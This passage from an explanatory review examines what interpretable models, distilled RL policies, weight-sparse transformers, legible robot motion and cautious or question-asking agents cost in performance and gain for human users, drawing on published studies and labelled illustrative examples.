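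Rudin's example also depends on inputs that already mean something to people. A rule about age and prior offences is easy to read, but an equally long rule about pixel brightness is not. For images, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. This makes the comparison readable, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar.

### Data in tables

Much of the evidence on tables concerns generalised additive models, or GAMs. A GAM that estimates the chance of a loan default adds up a separate contribution from each column:

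score = constant + *f*<sub>1</sub>(income) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(age) + *f*<sub>3</sub>(debt) + …

Each *f* is a curve learned from the data, and a reader can plot it to see how, for example, the risk changes with age. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, treats linear models and point-scoring systems as special cases of this form. In a plain GAM, the effect of debt cannot depend on income. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), a popular modern version, can add terms for selected pairs of columns, which makes them more flexible but gives the reader more to look at.

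Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Readable models could still be less accurate on average, since the trade-off is not strict if they are more accurate on some datasets.

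Matching the familiar black boxes may no longer be enough, because the strongest ones have improved since that comparison. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a "living" benchmark for tabular data, which can add new methods as they appear. In November 2026, *TabAbax* (2026) reported that tabular foundation models led the standings on the benchmark's 51 datasets. These models are neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions for a new one.

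The standings use Elo ratings, the system from chess. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, had a rating of 1,957. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had 1,411 even after tuning and with several versions combined. That gap corresponds to Kumo-Tabular winning about 96% of the time. Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so the differences in accuracy may be small, but a readable model that only matches LightGBM is now some way behind the best available model.

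How much a designer gives up also depends on which readable model replaces the black box. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a number such as a price) and 79 for classification into two groups. Their results show how much readable models differ from one another, but not how much a designer loses by choosing one over a black box, because they didn't test any black boxes.

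In regression, the differences were large and consistent. EBMs came first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Ordinary linear models came last. In classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly. Billa and colleagues found no stable order among the rest, and they could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which classifier would do best on it.

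The leaderboards in *TabAbax* show a similar difference for linear models, the only readable family on its second benchmark. Tuned linear models won 13% of their comparisons on 44 regression datasets and 26% on 98 classification datasets. A study that uses linear regression as its readable model therefore mostly measures the performance lost by assuming straight-line relationships, which is larger than the loss from requiring readability.

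Billa and colleagues also measured training time. One of their methods, GOSDT, searches for the best possible small decision tree, whereas ordinary programs build a tree one split at a time without revising earlier splits. GOSDT produced much smaller trees that were only slightly less accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train. The extra time hardly matters for a model that a bank retrains once a year, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that has to update its model while it works.

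### Turning a neural network into a tree

An agent that makes a series of decisions usually learns its policy by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Neural networks suit this process because small changes to their weights produce small changes in behaviour. A decision tree is harder to adjust gradually, since moving one branch can change many actions at once. Researchers therefore often train a neural network, then train a tree to imitate it, a method called distillation.

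Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, set out a general procedure:

1. Take a neural network that already does the task well. This is the expert.
2. Let the expert act in the simulator, and record each situation together with the action it chose.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts the action from the situation.
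4. Let the tree act, and record the situations it gets into. Label each one with the action the expert would have chosen there.
5. Add these records to the earlier ones, fit a new tree to all of them, and repeat from step 4.

Stopping after step 3 gives a simpler method called behaviour cloning. The resulting tree makes small mistakes that lead it into situations it has no examples of, because the expert never visited them. Steps 4 and 5 add those examples. The full procedure, called DAgger, did better than behaviour cloning on both the simple control tasks and the simulated robots.

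A further variant, Q-DAgger, gives some situations more weight when it fits the tree. The weight of a situation *s* is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the reward the expert expects from *s* onwards and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward it expects after taking action *a* first. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight shows how much the worst possible action would cost. A small tree cannot copy the expert everywhere, and this rule makes it copy most carefully where a mistake would be expensive, such as at the edge of a cliff.

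A distilled policy can be very short. One of Kohler and colleagues' examples controls a car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position *x* and velocity *v* and takes the action with the highest score:

- push left: 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205*x* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- push right: −0.763*x* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a car rolling right at 0.01 gets scores of about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. If it rolls left at the same speed, the scores are about 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. A reader can work out with a little arithmetic that the car tends to push in the direction it is already moving, which builds the momentum it needs.

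### What distilled policies lose

Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies for 16 tasks: eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They used ordinary decision trees with 4 to 128 nodes, trees that branch on combinations of inputs, linear formulas, and very small neural networks. The distilled policies almost always matched the experts on the simple control problems, but on average fell short of them on the robots and Atari games.

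These averages combine all kinds of policy, including the small neural networks, so they do not show how trees alone performed. Small networks tended to do best on the control problems, and trees on the Atari games. The Atari results come from only about 400 policies, compared with 35,000 for the control problems.

The number of inputs seems to matter most. Some fairly simple policies solved the game Pong, which has 20 inputs, and the robot task HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. In the Atari games, the researchers gave the policies the positions of objects on the screen instead of raw pixels, which made the inputs easier to read. An agent that works from a camera would first need another system to find the objects, probably a neural network that nobody can read.

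In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten neural networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves, each holding one action. The table shows the average reward and its spread for seven of the tasks. Each task has its own reward scale.

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
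| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, with variable thrust | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |

The HalfCheetah tree lost 44% of the network's reward, far more than the spread in either result. Ringer and Tokic suggest that 1,024 leaves were too few. That is plausible, because a tree with 1,024 leaves can give at most 1,024 different combinations of commands to the robot's six joints, whereas a network can vary each command smoothly. Swimmer has only two joints, and its tree lost no reward. The HalfCheetah tree still scored well above 3,000, the level at which Kohler and colleagues count the task as solved, so the loss matters only if the user needs the robot to run fast.

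For Walker2d, the spread of the tree's rewards is more than half their average, which suggests that it walked well on some runs and fell on others. The tree is often less consistent even where the average hardly changes. In CartPole, the network scored the full 500 points every time, while its tree averaged 488 with a spread of 59. A supervisor might care more about the inconsistency than about the 12-point drop in average score.

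The LunarLander result is weak evidence that readability can improve performance. The tree scored 233 and the network 149, but their spreads overlap. The network also fell short of 200, the score at which Kohler and colleagues count LunarLander as solved. Ringer and Tokic suspect that it had overfitted, meaning that it had learned details of its training that didn't help it elsewhere. The result shows that a tree can beat a mediocre neural network, but we can infer little from it about how a tree would compare with a good one.

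A tree with 1,024 leaves is also not very readable, so Ringer and Tokic pruned their trees. Their best method counts how often the policy passes through each branching point, removes the least-used ones in batches, and runs the policy again. If the reward drops too far, the method restores the batch and tries again with half of it. The results for LunarLander with variable thrust were as follows.

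| Leaves | Reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 ± 96 | 90% |
| 126 | 164 ± 150 | 62% |
| 116 | 138 ± 164 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 ± 91 | 78% |
| 29 | 185 ± 131 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, even though it was pruned further. Removing bad branches may have helped, but with spreads this wide, some of the difference is probably chance. A designer who tests dozens of trees and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to overestimate its performance, and should test it again on new runs.

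Both studies measured readability without asking people to read the policies. Ringer and Tokic counted leaves. Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as a plain list of Python instructions, then measured its running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision and its size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can give different results because a person follows only one path through a tree to reach a decision. Trees were more readable than small neural networks when judged by running time, but sometimes less readable when judged by size. Whether a readable policy loses performance therefore depends partly on its use, since checking a single action and auditing the whole policy may call for different models.

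### Language models with few connections

A modern language model is far too large to distil into a tree. It is a type of neural network called a transformer, in which numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects others. In an ordinary, "dense" model, almost all the weights are nonzero, so each unit affects many others and often responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights were zero, by setting all but the largest to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

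The models learned to continue Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task they looked for the smallest "circuit", a set of units and connections that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in general.

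The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the model copies the type of the opening mark. The researchers checked that the circuits mattered by deleting them from the full model, which then did much worse on the tasks.

Reading another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It decides by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers gave the model long lists, it chose the wrong ending. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, so studying the readable model also revealed a weakness in models that nobody could read.

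Sparsity lowers capability, however. When Gao and colleagues kept a model's total size fixed and set more weights to zero, its circuits became smaller but its predictions became worse. They could improve both by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, because the connections could then go in more places. A designer can therefore recover lost capability with more computing, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run.

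Better software might reduce that figure, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to become as efficient as dense ones, and they rule out training a readable frontier model this way. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Even in the small models, a researcher needed about a day to understand each of three circuits that the team had picked because they looked simple.

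The method can also be used without replacing the dense model. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In early tests, they changed a readable unit in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, whose output changed as expected. If the dense model still makes the decisions, the sparse one is supplemental. The dense model then loses no capability, but users have to trust that the sparse model works the same way.

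Readable circuits for 20 chosen tasks do not make a whole model readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a separate language model write a short rule describing those places. A good rule had to cover most of the places where the weight mattered and exclude most others. They then tested each rule on new text.

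| Model | Rule worked on the text it came from | Rule worked reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, trained on code | 37.3% of nonzero weights | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share a design and a body of text. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable description about sixfold, but more than 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse story model still lacked one. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% for Pythia-70m shows how easily a plausible description can fail on new text.

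Weight sparsity is one of several ways to build readability into a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, also lists methods that limit how many units are active at once, limit how many earlier words the model can use, or replace the network's basic operations.

### What users gain from a readable model

A designer who accepts a loss in core performance for a readable model presumably expects people to do something useful with it. The best-known test of this is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result.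 The models' predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in the results came from what people saw.

People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as overpricing an apartment with an unusual layout. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these people.

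The last finding weakens the case that a readable model can make up for lost accuracy by helping its users. The invented example in the previous section assumed that a readable model would help users correct far more errors, but in this experiment, showing people the model's workings made them worse at correcting errors. If the same happened with a readable model that was also less accurate, joint performance would fall for both reasons. The participants were not experts on New York property, though, and a specialist who knows what the numbers should look like might do better.

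The predictions were identical, so the experiment tested the display of a model's workings, which is a supplemental feature. A designer can build a readable model and still decide who sees its workings. For example, the designer might show just the decision to an operator with seconds to act, and the whole tree to an engineer investigating an accident.

Readable models may be no easier for people to understand than black boxes. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in two areas of public policy, measuring understanding partly by whether people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important input. People sometimes understood the black boxes as well as the interpretable models, and extra information about a model could confuse them.

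A German user study reached a compatible result. According to *Research paper published in IJIM*, a summary of the study by the university OVGU, algorithms fall into three groups rather than along a smooth scale from accurate to explainable. Users may not find an algorithm easy to understand even if it looks interpretable on technical grounds.

The clearest benefits so far have gone to readers with time and a specific question, such as the researchers who predicted the bracket mistake. In Rudin's legal example, clerical errors in a defendant's record can change a COMPAS score, and the defendant may never find out because the formula is secret. With the three-rule list, a defendant can check the recorded age, sex and number of prior offences, and work out whether correcting an error would change the prediction.

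## What does a robot lose when it moves so that people can read its goal?

A person who shares a workbench or a hallway with a robot needs to know where it is heading, but has no time to read a decision tree. The robot can show its goal through the shape of its path. The path that shows the goal soonest is rarely the shortest, so the robot usually travels farther and takes longer. In one experiment with a real robot arm, moving this way lengthened the task by 12%. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people can do once they know the goal.

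### Legible and predictable motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The most predictable path maximises P(path | goal), whereas the most legible one maximises P(goal | path so far). Predictable motion is closely related to explicable planning, which also aims to match what the user expects.

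Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

If a robot would be very unlikely to take its efficient path when heading for any other goal, the most predictable path is also the most legible. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with a destination at each end, where a robot that drives straight toward one end can't be on its way to the other.

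The most predictable path and the path that reveals the goal soonest differ when possible goals lie close together. Suppose a robot hand must travel about a metre to the right-hand one of two cups that stand 20 cm apart. A straight line is predictable, but for much of the trip it would suit the left-hand cup almost as well. If the hand swings out to the right first, an observer can rule out the left-hand cup sooner, but the hand travels further.

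Dragan and colleagues model the observer as someone who expects the robot to be efficient. In a simplified version that uses distance as the cost, the observer asks how much of a detour the robot would have made if a given cup were its goal:

detour = distance so far + shortest distance still to go − shortest distance from the start.

The probability the observer assigns to each cup is then proportional to exp(−detour/*k*), where *k* sets how much inefficiency the observer tolerates. The figures below are invented and assume that *k* is 2 cm, that the observer initially considers both cups equally likely, and that the hand moves straight to a point 50 cm forward, then straight to the right-hand cup.

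| Hand's distance right of centre, 50 cm forward | Length of whole path | Belief in the right-hand cup at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (straight line) | 100.5 cm | 73% |
| 15 cm | 102.5 cm | 94% |
| 25 cm | 108.1 cm | 99% |

The first 10 cm of swing adds 2 cm to the path and raises the observer's belief by more than 20 percentage points, while the next 10 cm adds nearly 6 cm and raises it by only about 4 points. A little exaggeration therefore gives most of the benefit, at least if observers reason as the model assumes.

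People stop reading a robot's goal from its path when the path becomes too strange. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) uses a "trust region" to limit how surprising the planned path may become. Within that limit, people read the robot's goal significantly better. Beyond it, they found the motion confusing and were less confident that they knew the goal.

### The weight on legibility

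Designers can make a robot's motion legible by using legibility as the transparency term in the weighted objective from the optimisation argument. The robot then maximises its task score plus λ times legibility. Legible motion is integral wherever setting λ to zero would change the robot's path. In an unambiguous scene, the path may stay the same.

Planners usually give the early part of the path more weight, because any path makes the goal obvious by the end. Goyal and colleagues had their robot plan ten steps of 0.3 seconds ahead and made legibility in the first step count ten times as much as in the last. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner whose motion can be adjusted from deliberately ambiguous, through predictable, to as legible as possible. At the most legible setting, the simulated arm still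 reached its target every time. Legibility therefore need not make a robot fail, but this measure of success doesn't account for delay, and no people took part. Deliberately ambiguous motion also has uses. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) treats legible and illegible motion together, for scenes with several observers.

### Making tea with a robot

Early tests of legible motion used videos, and viewers only had to guess the robot's goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people work beside a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup for each tea order while the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the participant had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. In the order used as the test, the possible cups stood close together.

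Participants recognised the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They also tended to put the last ingredient on the tray sooner, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Videos showed that part of the gain disappeared because some people guessed the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. In another order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion made no difference to how soon people recognised the cup.

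The researchers gave every movement the same duration, so the experiment can't show what the robot lost by moving legibly. A legible path is longer, and the hand moved faster along it to finish in the same time. Equal durations were the right choice for studying how people infer goals, but a robot already at its speed limit would have taken longer on the legible path.

Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion, and they tended to rate it as more predictable, although it was less predictable by design. Some described the efficient motion as inefficient. In an online follow-up, 16 people with no task to coordinate picked the efficient motion as the one they had expected about 70% of the time. People seem to have decided afterwards that the motion they found easier to work with was the natural one. A questionnaire about predictability may therefore measure how smoothly the work went.

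### Sharing control of an arm

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot estimates what the person is reaching for and helps. Engineers design such systems mainly for people with motor impairments. If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell from an efficient movement which one the robot has chosen, and has to keep steering in case the choice is wrong.

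Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the movement itself reveal the robot's estimate. They preferred this to a screen, which requires extra hardware and divides the user's attention. Their robot repeats three steps 30 times a second:

1. It updates the probability of each object from the user's joystick input.
2. It considers a range of directions around the straight line to the likeliest object and picks the one with the best total of task score and weighted legibility. The task score is higher the closer the movement brings the arm to that object. Legibility is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the movement would be from a person reaching for that object, divided by how probable it would be from a person reaching for the object most easily confused with it.
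3. It blends its own movement with the user's. The user supplies 60% of the blend at first and as little as 20% once the robot is confident and close to the object. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot carries on alone.

Twenty people tried a simulated version with two targets close together. Halfway through each trip, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants which target the robot had inferred and whether it had understood their intention. The ratings are out of 10.

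| Weight λ | Named the robot's inferred target correctly | Thought the robot had understood | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 38% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Without legibility, people did little better than a coin toss. A medium weight on legibility produced nearly all of the improvement, which fits the diminishing returns in the cup example. Doubling the weight made the motion seem more intuitive but did not improve collaboration, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

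Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, the average trip took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91), but control effort fell by 27%, and average ratings for intuitiveness and collaboration rose from about 5 to more than 8. Liu and colleagues define control effort as the average size of the joystick input at each moment, which does not account for the longer trip. Multiplying the averages by the trip times suggests that total input fell by roughly 18%. That reduction would still be useful for someone who tires easily, although Liu and colleagues do not report whether any participant had a motor impairment.

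The most serious gap in Liu and colleagues' evidence is that they did not test what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong goal. Near the wrong object, the robot would supply up to 80% of the movement and exaggerate it in the wrong direction. The exaggeration should help the user notice the mistake sooner, which is one intended benefit of legible motion, but the user would have to correct the arm with as little as 20% of the control. Resisting the movement should lower the robot's confidence and return some control to the user, but the experiments don't show how quickly. The saving in effort is therefore evidence only about a robot that usually predicts the user's goal correctly.

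A test with only two candidate objects is also an easy case. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robots reach for objects on a table and guess the target partway through. Two planners designed for legible motion performed about equally well with five objects in a row. With 20 objects, the planner that steers the hand away from neighbouring objects was significantly easier to read than the other. Swinging away from one object in a crowded scene often means swinging toward another, so a good result with two objects may not carry over to such scenes.

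### Passing in a hallway

Two people who meet in a hallway need to know on which side to pass, and rarely care where the other is going. Goyal and colleagues built a hallway 2 metres wide and had 45 people walk up and down it, placing stickers on a pad at each end, while a robot drove the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One used ordinary motion with no legibility term, another signalled its destination, and a third signalled a passing side chosen at random and kept to it. The other two adapted to the walker. One signalled the side it predicted the walker would not take, and the other, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging.

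The researchers calculated at every moment how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once this distance reached 0.8 metres and stayed there. The table shows how long before the closest approach this happened.

| What the robot signalled | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
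|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Fixed, random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Side opposite the walker's predicted one | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Nothing (ordinary motion) | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

Signalling the destination was no better than ordinary motion, as Bayes' rule would suggest. The walker already knew which end of the hallway the robot was heading for, so signalling it added no information, and the robot also did less to get out of the way. With all three robots that signalled a side, the robot and the walker settled on sides about a second earlier, and people sped up and slowed down less. Of these three, people rated only the two adaptive robots as more competent than the ordinary one.

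Some of that benefit may come from the robot moving aside rather than from its signal. The robots that signalled a side also did more of the avoiding, which helps the walker even if the walker learns nothing from it. The random version partly separates the two explanations. It followed the usual side of the hallway only about half the time, compared with 76% of encounters for ordinary motion, and still resolved conflicts earlier. Committing early to a side therefore seems to help even when it is the less conventional side. Goyal and colleagues added this exploratory timing analysis after the experiment, and their robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second. They also measured how people walked, but not how much time the robot lost by steering wide.

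Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Conflicts were resolved 2.35 seconds ahead with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds ahead with the other adaptive robot and 0.81 seconds ahead with the ordinary robot. These people walked more slowly than the first group, so the times are best compared within this group. They again changed speed less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the ordinary robot, but their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

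### Correcting a robot that may be wrong

Legible motion should also help supervisors step in sooner when a robot is heading for the wrong place. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people. Each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes and pushed the arm toward the right hole whenever that seemed necessary. The robot's motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, and its plan was right in either 25% or 75% of trials.

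Legible motion did not make people significantly better at judging when to step in, and there was no evidence that they stepped in earlier. The robot's competence mattered more. People failed to correct 11% of the less competent robot's mistakes but 3% of the more competent robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 10% of the more competent robot's successful trials, compared with 2% of the less competent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a more competent robot to a higher standard and give a less competent one the benefit of the doubt.

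With ten people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of legibility. Legible motion may also have helped little because it reveals the goal early, while supervisors seemed to wait until they were sure. With legible or predictable motion, they typically stepped in when only 4% to 16% of the path remained. In half of the planned failures, the robot also put the shape on the bench instead of in a wrong hole, and an exaggerated curve may not help much if the supervisor isn't considering the bench as a possible target.

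People who pushed harder generally made more precise corrections, and engineers rely on that link when they train robots from such corrections. The one unwelcome effect of legibility was a significantly weaker link than with predictable motion when the robot was less competent.

### Gestures, lights and words

A robot can also signal with its body, as people do when they lean into a turn, without changing its route. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next.

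| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

The robot followed the same route within each scenario regardless of which signal it gave, so even its body movements were supplemental to the choice of route. Human-like movement is integral only when the route itself is the signal. The body movements tripled the share of correct predictions but did not raise viewers' confidence or their trust in the robot. Combining several signals did not make predictions more accurate than words alone.

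The comparison favours words because a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly matches one of the questionnaire's answers, and a video has no traffic noise or awkward viewing angles. The body movements were also not optimised to be easy to read. Even so, a designer should ask whether a light or a spoken phrase would convey the goal before accepting a longer path.

Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, had people take small pegs from a robot arm in virtual reality. People did better when the arm moved smoothly, like a human's, but the benefit seemed to come from the way it slowed gently just before the handover. They also did better when the arm showed earlier how they would have to pick up the peg. Both results favour giving people the information they need for their next action over imitating a person.

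### When a slower robot saves time or effort

Suppose the robot needs *R* seconds for its part of a job. The user needs *c* seconds to recognise the robot's goal and then *h* seconds for work that depends on it. The pair finishes after

max(*R*, *c* + *h*).

Legible motion increases *R* and reduces *c*, so it can save time only if the user would otherwise finish last. Suppose, for illustration, that *R* is 8 seconds, *c* is 5 and *h* is 6, so the job takes 11 seconds. If legible motion adds 1 second to the robot's part (*R*) and saves the user 2 (*c*), the job takes 9 seconds. But if the user's own work (*h*) takes only 2 seconds, the job takes 8 seconds with efficient motion and 9 with legible motion, because the user finishes before the robot either way.

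The tea task was closer to the second case. Dragan and colleagues report that the robot took longer than the participants to do its part, so an earlier start by the participant would not normally have completed the order sooner, but a slower robot would have delayed it. Legible motion should help more when the person has the longer job, for example when an assembler must choose and fit the part that matches what the robot is fetching.

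In shared control, the user has no separate job to start, so a longer path lengthens the whole task. It may reduce the user's effort, but whether that is worth an extra 1.2 seconds depends on the user. Someone with limited strength may accept the delay for every cup, while a worker who moves hundreds of boxes an hour may not. In a hallway, the robot can steer wider so that a person can keep walking without slowing down, which makes sense wherever people's time is worth more than the robot's.

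In all these settings, people gain from an exaggerated path only when they are unsure of the goal. They learn nothing from it once they know which cup comes next, or when only one object is within reach. A planner can therefore raise λ only when several goals fit the path so far and someone nearby is waiting to learn the goal before acting.

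## What is gained and lost when caution, asking for help or deferring is built into an agent?

A robot can show people its goal by the path it takes, and its limits by slowing down near danger, asking a question or handing a case to someone else. These are all integral transparency features. Caution can prevent accidents, and a question can bring in information that the agent lacks, but these behaviours slow the work and take more of the user's time. In one experiment, asking for help raised a robot's success rate at a sorting task from 38% to 74%, but the robot asked in 92% of its trials.

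### Limits on danger

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns to earn reward while keeping dangerous events rare. Let *J*(π) be the average reward of policy π and *C*(π) its average number of dangerous events. Designers can set a limit *d* and have the agent

maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*,

or they can put a price λ on each event and have it maximise *J*(π) − λ*C*(π). By the optimisation argument, neither method can raise the best achievable reward. How much reward it costs depends on the choices available, as in this invented example of a delivery robot.

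| Driving style | Deliveries per day | Collisions per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 |
| Moderate | 92 | 10 |
| Slow | 70 | 2 |

Moderate driving loses 8 deliveries a day and avoids 30 collisions. Slowing down further loses another 22 deliveries a day but avoids only 8 more collisions. Moderate driving is therefore the best choice if the limit is 10 collisions, or if avoiding one collision is worth between about 27 and 275 deliveries.

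Both formulas use averages, so a policy with one disastrous day can score as well as one with small, regular losses. To account for this, a risk penalty lowers a policy's score according to how widely its results vary or how bad its worst few per cent of runs are.

Users may benefit from an agent's caution without learning much from it. A supervisor who sees a vehicle slow down can't tell whether it has detected a hazard or has a weak battery. Israelsen and Ahmed's survey doesn't test whether users notice when an agent behaves safely or rely on it differently as a result.

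### When a question is worth asking

A question leaves the user with less to guess, because it names what the agent doesn't know. It also interrupts the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave agents built on language models the same kind of rule as the navigating robot in Israelsen and Ahmed's survey. The agent asks if

expected value after the answer − expected value of acting now > cost of asking.

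To estimate the first term, the agent simulates each likely answer, works out the best action after it, and averages the results.

Suppose a user sends an office robot for "the blue folder", but there are two blue folders and the robot is 80% sure which one the user means. Handling the right folder is worth 10 points. The table shows the most that asking the user could be worth in four invented situations.

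| Situation | Acting now | After asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong folder is worth nothing | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| As above, but the user answers correctly only 90% of the time | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| The robot will shred the folder, and shredding the wrong one costs 30 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| The user can exchange a wrong folder at a cost of 1 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.2 |

If the penalty for an interruption is 1.5 points, the robot should ask only in the first and third situations. A robot that asked whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold would treat all four alike. The value of asking also depends on the user's accuracy. In the second row, a user who is right only 80% of the time would add nothing, since the robot is already right that often.

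Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. In a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The agent may have overestimated how useful the answers would be, because its probabilities came from a language model and were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

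*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extended the rule to situations where the user can correct a mistake afterwards, as in the last row of the table. Its agent, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and being corrected. In a question-answering test, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections REVOIR needed, but increased it for every other method.

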